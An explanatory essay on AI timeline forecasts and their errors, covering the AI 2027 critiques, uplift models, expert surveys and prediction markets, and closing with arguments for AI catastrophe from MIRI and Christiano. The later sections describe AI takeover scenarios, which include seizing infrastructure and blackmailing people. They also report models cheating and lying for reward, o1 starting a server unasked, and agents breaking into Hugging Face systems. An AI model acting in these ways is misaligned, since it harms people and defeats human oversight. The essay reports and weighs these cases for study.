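Lifland defends such a curve by arguing that long tasks eventually stop requiring new skills, so going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from 1-day to 10-day tasks. titotal replied that, late on the curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years in about five weeks, while the available computing power, data and staff would hardly change. Lifland accepted that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary. The objection matters more for his forecast than for Jurkovic's,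 because his 10-year requirement extends the curve to where the horizon doubles in less than a month.

A second criticism concerned the speed-up from AI research assistance. titotal applied the equation to past years and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. A commenter suggested modelling progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, with only the AI part growing exponentially.

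The authors disclosed in December 2025 that they had intended something like this, but their code contained a mistake. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the milestone, the part due to AI (the multiplier minus 1) grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Its geometric midpoint is 0.87, so the multiplier halfway should be 1.87. The code didn't subtract 1 before taking the midpoint, so it produced 3.06. The mistake made the median date about nine months earlier.

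titotal also found that the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. The forecasters had typed in their own ranges for the date instead. A graph in AI 2027 that showed time horizons rising to a superhuman coder did not come from the model either, and assumed that each doubling took 15% less time rather than 10%. Lifland said the team had run out of time to plot a real simulation. A correct graph would have put new AI models slightly above the predicted line, when the team had been presenting them as right on it.

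To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. The predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several corrections. They defended using judgement where no data exist, because leaving out an important factor is also a guess about its size. They called the model the least bad one available and still regarded superhuman coders by 2027 as a serious possibility. Lifland added that someone who ruled out the superexponential curve but accepted the rest would still get a chance above 10% by the end of 2027. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, reports that its author had done roughly the same when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

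*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the critique but finds that it sometimes requires too close a match with past data. That objection is fair for a model meant to combine judgements. But the backward calculation compared the model with its own authors' estimate of the recent past, and the mismatch pointed towards a real mistake.

Some commenters on the critique thought the authors had chosen inputs to fit dates they already believed. Lifland agreed that so many free inputs were a reason for distrust, but said the modelling had changed his dates and Kokotajlo's. It later changed them again. Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025 after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, and the revisions moved his medians to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement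 in AI software takes more research than the last.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both earlier models. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good system with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled.

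**Automating coding.** The original version extended METR's time horizons to the estimated length an AC would need. It then adjusted the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that doublings get easier. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching from a superexponential to an exponential trend delayed the forecast AC date by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date was 2030.

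**Automating research taste.** Faster coding lets a company prepare experiments more quickly, but the company still needs computing power to run them. The model therefore also tracks research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. AI first replaces the researchers with the weakest taste, so the company's average rises slowly at first, then faster as AI overtakes the rest. The stage ends at the SAR milestone, when AI matches the best human researcher. How long that takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast it improves, and how much the shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

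**Feedback into progress.** Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The model represents the link to software efficiency like this:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here S is software efficiency and R is research effort, which is research taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. If β is 1 and AI doubles R, S grows twice as fast at first, but by the time S has doubled, its growth rate has fallen back to the old level unless R has risen again. In the original AI 2027 timelines model, doubling research speed once would have doubled the growth rate permanently.

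Whether progress keeps accelerating after the SAR milestone depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for problems getting harder. In the AI Futures Project's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter. More computing power also adds to progress, so AI could keep improving quickly even in the median case.

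METR's time horizons are the best-measured input. Past growth in computing power and staff is also based on data, but the authors have to forecast future growth. They judged how long a horizon an AC would need and whether doublings would get easier. To estimate how fast research taste would improve, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. There is now a little direct evidence on taste, but it is mixed. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites unpublished results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research tasks with checkable answers, but METR found that models could not design useful tests of AI.

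Lifland's median inputs gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder in the new model, compared with January 2027 in the original time-horizon model with superexponential growth. About two years of that five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. Another year came from treating experiments as limited by computing power, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from other changed estimates. The authors say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. A forecast that can move by five years because of modelling changes needs a wider margin of error than the model's simulations give, and Lifland widened his.

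METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provides a partial check from outside the group. It keeps the main idea of the larger model with fewer parts and reaches fairly similar conclusions. Its date depends most on how strong diminishing returns are and how quickly rising effective compute automates real tasks. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, it projects that software efficiency will increase by a factor of between a thousand and a hundred million by 2035. This suggests that the larger model's answer doesn't depend on its extra detail, but the two models have the same basic structure and could share a mistake.

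### Three ways to fix the Automated Coder

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, added two alternatives to the time horizon. Each of the three methods sets the capability level at which the AC arrives, and the rest of the model then calculates when AI will reach that level. The authors run the methods separately, and each author chooses the weights for combining the results.

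METR measures the time horizon directly, which is an advantage, but the horizon that a superhuman coder needs is very uncertain. Lifland's 2025 range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years of work, which is almost fourteen doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, that range alone spreads the arrival date over more than five years. The current horizon is uncertain too, because METR's older tasks are too easy for the best models.

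The authors most trust extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed. It gives a clearer threshold for an AC because it measures AI's help directly. The full model puts uplift at about 32 when an AC arrives, but the authors use 20 in a simpler calculation because companies can also use AI for coding that it does less efficiently than people. Even if the right number were 40, the AC would arrive only about five months later at Kokotajlo's growth rate. But nobody has a good series of uplift measurements, and most of the existing data is people's opinions of how much AI helps them. Halstead also worries that uplift's growth could slow if AI's reliability and honesty improve more slowly than its technical skill.

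Companies count revenue carefully, but it is only loosely related to whether AI can replace programmers. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is roughly a year of progress. The forecasters extend this relation to the revenue they would expect at the AC milestone, but they have to guess that figure. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to train models. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they use their judgement to adjust the measured trend, setting the current rate at five to seven times a year instead of ten.

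### Working the uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is uplift minus 1. The simple model assumes that this part doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months.

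Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | March 2030 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
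| Uplift at AC 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Estimates of present uplift cover almost this whole range. A METR study published in February 2026 found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean of 4 in an internal survey in April. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all of AI research, which presumably implies a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's 2 is a compromise that treats METR's lowest figure as roughly a lower bound.

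METR's figures were also at least six months old by August. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as the model assumes, an uplift of 1.2 in February would have grown to about 1.45 by August, and the April 2030 date would be too late.

The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole calculation, but the evidence for it is weaker. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend, so part of the jump might have been a one-off. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he gave weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's impression that growth was slower.

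Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues argue that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown, which is correct if staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. But the exaggeration could well have grown, and seven months of survey answers can't rule that out. People who watch an agent write most of their code may notice the time they save more than the time they spend checking it.

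Anyone who rejects the survey as a measure of present uplift also has little reason to accept a doubling time that comes mainly from the same survey. Combining an uplift of 1.04 with a doubling time of 10 months puts the AC in January 2034. The table changes only one estimate at a time, which makes the date look more certain than it is.

The full model adds some effects to the simple one. AI's help speeds up the growth of effective compute, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 shortens as the AC gets close. Slower growth in computing power or staff has the opposite effect.

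### When the three methods agree

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates for the AC. Lifland and colleagues found this agreement surprising and "somewhat encouraging". It made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, and he gave a narrower distribution than the model did.

The methods use different data. If revenue had stalled while time horizons kept rising, or if programmers had reported no increase in benefit from AI, the methods would probably have given different dates. So their agreement is some evidence that the same progress is driving all three trends.

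It is much weaker evidence that the date is right. Kokotajlo chose the threshold for each method, and he already had a view about when the AC would come. Someone who expects it in 2028 will tend to think that the revenue level projected for around 2028 is a plausible threshold. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but may still have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same model, so if its forecast of computing power is too high, all three dates will be too early.

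The authors' forecasts differ by much more than the results of Kokotajlo's three methods do. In August 2026, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, they gave median dates for the AC of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, and Lifland's was October 2070. They share a model and most of their evidence, so these differences come mainly from judgement.

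Independent forecasters could provide a better test by choosing the finishing lines without seeing the resulting dates. The uplift forecast can also be checked before any AC exists. Kokotajlo's medians imply that AI will speed up coding at the leading companies by a factor of about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. Good measurements repeated every few months would show fairly soon whether the doubling time is near 5 months, even if they all overstated AI's contribution by the same factor.

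## Pooling the judgement of many forecasters

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland share a model, but their median dates for an Automated Coder are more than two years apart. Another option is to ask hundreds or thousands of people and combine their answers, instead of choosing one of these dates.

### Why combine forecasts

Suppose forecasters' dates for a milestone are typically ten years off, some too early and some too late. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average of 100 forecasts is typically only one year off. Forecasters also use different methods. Some start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), while others start from the latest test results or from a model. A coding mistake like the one in the AI 2027 timelines model would mislead only those who relied on it.

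Averaging probabilities also helps when the errors are not independent. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The pooled forecast of 40% scores 0.36, and lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, the pooled forecast scores 0.16, compared with an average of 0.20. The best forecaster may still beat the pooled forecast, but the pooled forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, so pooling makes sense for anyone who can't tell which forecaster is best.

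A simple average mostly ignores how extreme the low forecasts are. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of two people who answer 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, another way to pool forecasts, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean is the better choice if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, but not if she was overconfident.

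### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The superforecasters predicted geopolitical events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments.

Panellists answer a new set of questions each month and explain their reasoning. The institute usually reports each group's median answer, which alone doesn't show how much the group's members disagree or how uncertain each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

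The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's 2026 forecast of AGI. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill but doesn't require success in every occupation.

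Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, the experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s, not by 2050. The figures are approximate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

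Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Differing definitions probably explain little of this gap, since LEAP's definition is stricter about covering every occupation, but TED-AI has to match top experts. Timing may explain some of it, because LEAP's panel answered six months before METR reported on Anthropic.

Panellists also forecast when a model would reach an 8-hour time horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The longest such horizon was then 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of 8 hours. Even if it doubled only every 207 days, the slowest of METR's estimates, it would reach 8 hours in September 2027. The median expert either expected growth to slow considerably or gave the trend little weight. Some experts may also have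 doubted that METR could measure such a long horizon.

In an earlier LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The experts' average answer for slow progress was 28%, which the institute first reported as a 28% chance of slow progress. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 models, explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 28% of the panel to call it slow. The institute corrected its wording.

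A commenter on titotal's post defended this style of question, arguing that people may answer more honestly when they predict what others will say. The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it avoids the earlier mistake by asking for the probability of a majority. However, the institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so forecasters answering for 2050 have to imagine what a panel would say long after the real one has probably stopped meeting.

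### Inside the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

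The researchers' pooled forecast was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. AI Impacts defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group asks other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but in every survey it has been decades later:

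| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which gave them as 45 and 120 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the first forecast moved slightly earlier and the second moved 28 years later, so whether researchers seemed to expect AI sooner or later than before depended on which forecast a reader saw.

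Sarma and colleagues' point about deployment doesn't explain the gap, because the definition concerns only when someone could build the machines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people and then go unused for generations. He suspects they chose not to think too hard about it. AI Impacts itself says the reason for the gap is unclear.

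Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in what year a milestone will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having arrived, and asks the other half how likely it is to have arrived after a given number of years. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers, the median respondent in the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. In the second group, the median probability was 30% after 20 years and reached 50% only after 40 years, in 2063. AI Impacts keeps asking in several ways so that readers can see these effects.

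To get one forecast, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the probabilities for each year. It can't sensibly average the years instead. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Adamczewski suggests taking the median and combining the task and occupation questions:

| Question | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
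|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated date for automating all occupations is 2110, six years before the published one. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, although the choice has a large effect. He is much surer that a summary should show how far the respondents disagree. Many put the probability of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 near zero and many others put it near one, so a figure in the middle represents almost none of them.

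The survey also asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of such AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the idea that committed worriers produced the result, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

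Known gaps in the sample suggest that the pooled forecast dates are too late. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see newer systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

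A more serious problem with the 2042 date is its age. Respondents answered about three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model and before most of the recent growth in METR's time horizons.

### Metaculus and its resolution rules

On the prediction platform Metaculus, anyone can forecast and revise their answer at any time. Users compete for accuracy scores rather than staking money. The headline forecast is a median of users' current answers that gives more weight to recent ones. If five users answer 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2050, the ordinary median is 2033. If the users who answered 2040 and 2050 haven't returned for years and their answers count only a quarter as much, the weighted median is 2030. The weighting keeps old answers from slowing changes in the forecast, but it also lets a few active users move it.

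A forecast of AGI depends largely on the rules for what will settle the question. One of Metaculus's main AGI questions requires one unified software system to meet every criterion on a list. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the platform's AGI criteria include robotics. Software that automated all of an AI company's research but couldn't control a robot would leave such a question open, perhaps for years.

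The Metaculus question *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* used a different rule, under which a company's announcement would have been enough. It resolved as "No". A company could make such a claim without having AGI, or have AGI and keep it secret, so the question's probability was weak evidence of when AGI would exist.

### Errors that do not cancel

The case for large crowds is strongest when forecasters make independent mistakes, but people who forecast AI read the same test results, news and scenarios. If σ is the typical error of one forecaster, ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, and n is the number of forecasters, the typical error of their average is

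σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each forecaster is typically off by ten years (σ) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by 7.1 years, and so is the average of 10,000. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI, and disagreement on a panel doesn't show that it is low. A shared mistake that moves every forecaster's date ten years later doesn't change how far apart the dates are.

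Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are also only partly independent, because the people using them saw the same advances and often read each other's forecasts. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because all three methods show it.

Different crowds can still give very different answers. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* was a survey by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Its participants gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. They chose to take part, and adding more people like them would reduce random error but not any bias they share.

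Superforecasters may have their own bias, towards scepticism about AI progress. They earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where base rates are often useful, but a fast-moving technology offers few good precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. AI experts gave 8.6%, so knowing the field helped only a little. In LEAP, superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than the experts, which is some evidence that they are not just sceptical by habit.

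With more resolved questions, we could tell which forecasters to trust, but nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to use the result. LEAP's monthly questions help because many resolve within a year or two. But they mostly test whether someone can predict benchmarks, spending and adoption, and a forecaster who does that well could still be wrong about how far doing well on a benchmark is from AGI.

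Forecasters also disagree about whether AGI is already here. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but all the respondents could try the same products. Those who say AGI has arrived and those who say it needs a breakthrough must disagree about what counts as AGI or about what present systems can do, and averaging their dates would not resolve either disagreement.

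80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters, finds none especially reliable, and concludes that their forecasts together neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon. AI Impacts accepts that its numbers are rough, but argues that governments rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide whether to regulate it, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run surveys, but not to plan around the year 2042.

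## The case for predicting catastrophe before the machine exists

The forecasts described so far give dates for what AI will be able to do. Other predictions are about its consequences. Some people are confident that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone or permanently end human control of the world. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the people most confident about the outcome don't claim to know when anyone will.

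Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. They mean the title literally, but only for a superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's. MIRI expects that safer methods exist in principle, but doesn't think developers will have them in time for the next generations of AI.

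### The argument in order

MIRI's *The Problem*, which its staff wrote independently of the book, makes much the same argument. It has six main steps:

1. AI can become far more capable than humans, and probably will soon after it reaches human level.
2. Developers train AI systems without understanding how they work inside.
3. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently.
4. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
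5. Pursuing those goals will bring it into conflict with humans.
6. It will win.

MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that AI could progress rapidly past human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules always determine who won. METR's recent tests found AI much weaker at work that depends on judgement.

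AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think developers don't understand their own systems. Training starts with billions of random numbers, the model's "weights". An automated process repeatedly adjusts each of them slightly until the model gives good answers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without understanding photosynthesis. Developers can see how a model behaves, but they can't read its goals in the weights or write new ones there.

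MIRI uses "goal" to describe how a system behaves, not what it desires or feels. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense because it keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. MIRI considers long-range problem-solving and goal-directed behaviour essentially the same thing, because anyone who completes a long project in a changing world has to keep finding ways round obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an early case in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computers, and one of the servers was switched off by mistake. The model found an open port and started the server itself, which nobody had asked it to do.

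The claim about wrong goals relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, because sugar provided energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. In the same way, training a model to win people's approval might produce a goal that matches approval only under training conditions. A more powerful system might then drug people because that was an easier way to make them express happiness.

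The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for behaviour can produce an unintended goal, but not that it almost always does. Developers have advantages that evolution lacked, such as choosing the training material and testing the result. MIRI replies that training still finds simple solutions that work at the time but fail once the system becomes much more capable. Developers might also have to get the goals right on the first attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong ones could prevent them from trying again.

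An AI could come into conflict with humans without malice. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who might switch it off or change its goal is an obstacle, and having more power and resources makes the AI more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, though most have nothing against orangutans.

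Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would have enough advantages to win a conflict with humanity. They note that AI can copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. It could pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it, then take control of infrastructure and eventually of robots.

### Foreseeing the outcome without the date or route

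Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls from easy calls. How and when someone will build a superintelligence is a hard call, because small events could change the answer. Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains easy calls with an ice cube in a cup of water. The ice will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Likewise, Stockfish will beat a human player, even though nobody can predict its moves.

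The book includes a detailed story of how AI might wipe out humanity, but doesn't present it as a prediction. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, acknowledges that a specific story becomes very unlikely once its writer has made a few choices. It argues that the ending is more predictable than the story because many different stories lead to it.

This distinction is reasonable, since a doctor can be sure that an untreated illness will be fatal without knowing when the patient will die. But our confidence about ice and Stockfish comes from long experience with both, while confidence about superintelligence has to come from the six steps. Critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute whether anyone can test these steps in advance. The chess example also supports only the last step, because Stockfish's ability to beat any person who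 plays it is no reason to think that an AI would start a conflict with people.

MIRI is much more confident about the outcome than about the date. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. In 2025 they wrote that AI more capable than any human might arrive within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky was already sure of the outcome before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts a post from 1 April 2022, supposedly a joke, in which Yudkowsky called it "obvious" that humanity would not solve the problem of giving AI the right goals.

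Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who appears in Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but puts the chance of "doom" by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single AI can take control of the future, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He is disputing the last of the six steps. His reasons may justify a low number, but zero would mean that no future event could change his mind.

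A single figure for the probability of doom hides these differences. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends giving at least two figures, one for the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and one for the probability all things considered. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would certainly kill us, but that governments have an 80% chance of preventing anyone from building one, would give 100% for the first and 20% for the second.

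### Christiano's forecast for the next year

Paul Christiano attaches dates to the danger. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In an earlier remark, he saw a "reasonable chance" of disaster within six months but gave no probability. In November 2026 he gave several probabilities, each with its own deadline and condition.

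Christiano begins his main lecture in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, by claiming that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that a person could do as little to stop them as a private citizen could do to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during the takeover or soon afterwards, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would.

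He gave figures for the coming year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano* (2026):

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | Developers do not slow down | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |
| AI takeover within a year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover within a year | Full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow developers down | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
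| AI takeover, no deadline given | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |

The last row comes from the lectures. Patel also asked him whether he meant a risk of takeover within the next 6 to 12 months, and he said yes.

These estimates fit together fairly well. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at full speed, and the chance of a takeover after that is about one half, the combined chance is about 17%, which would count as significantly more than 10%. Christiano doesn't claim to have worked it out this way, and some of the one-half chance of takeover must fall after the first year. He also warns that there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar past events to guide an estimate, so any number is an opinion. "More like 10% than 1%" is also loose, because any probability above about 3%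 is closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio.

People can easily drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast's numbers. Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures, first gives the risk as perhaps 50% without "significant additional precautions", and then talks about driving "this risk down from 50%". Christiano's even odds were for the fastest and easiest path, which he hopes developers won't take. The interview's headline, that we could be 12 months away from AI that can overthrow the government, is a claim about what AI could do. His estimate for a takeover happening in that time is much lower.

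Forecasts with different deadlines are also easy to confuse. In 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, Christiano put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%. The 10% figure is lower because it covers only one year. He has become more worried since then.

His reasons for doubting that people would stay in control overlap with Yudkowsky and Soares's. He argues that training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and he sees much of the pattern of a takeover in that incident. The agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't regard humans as obstacles, and he counts these as the main missing steps. Both steps are large, since the argument for catastrophe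 depends on them.

Christiano differs from MIRI on how much policy and better methods could help. Patel summarizes him as thinking that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, whereas MIRI thinks success with present methods is extraordinarily unlikely. Christiano wants developers to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. He fears that otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, its technology might leak to someone who would not.

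### Multiplying the steps

An argument with several necessary steps is less certain than any one of them. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 95% per step, it is 74%. A 90% chance overall requires an average of more than 98% per step. Someone who finds every part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument quite convincing can therefore still think the conclusion is probably false.

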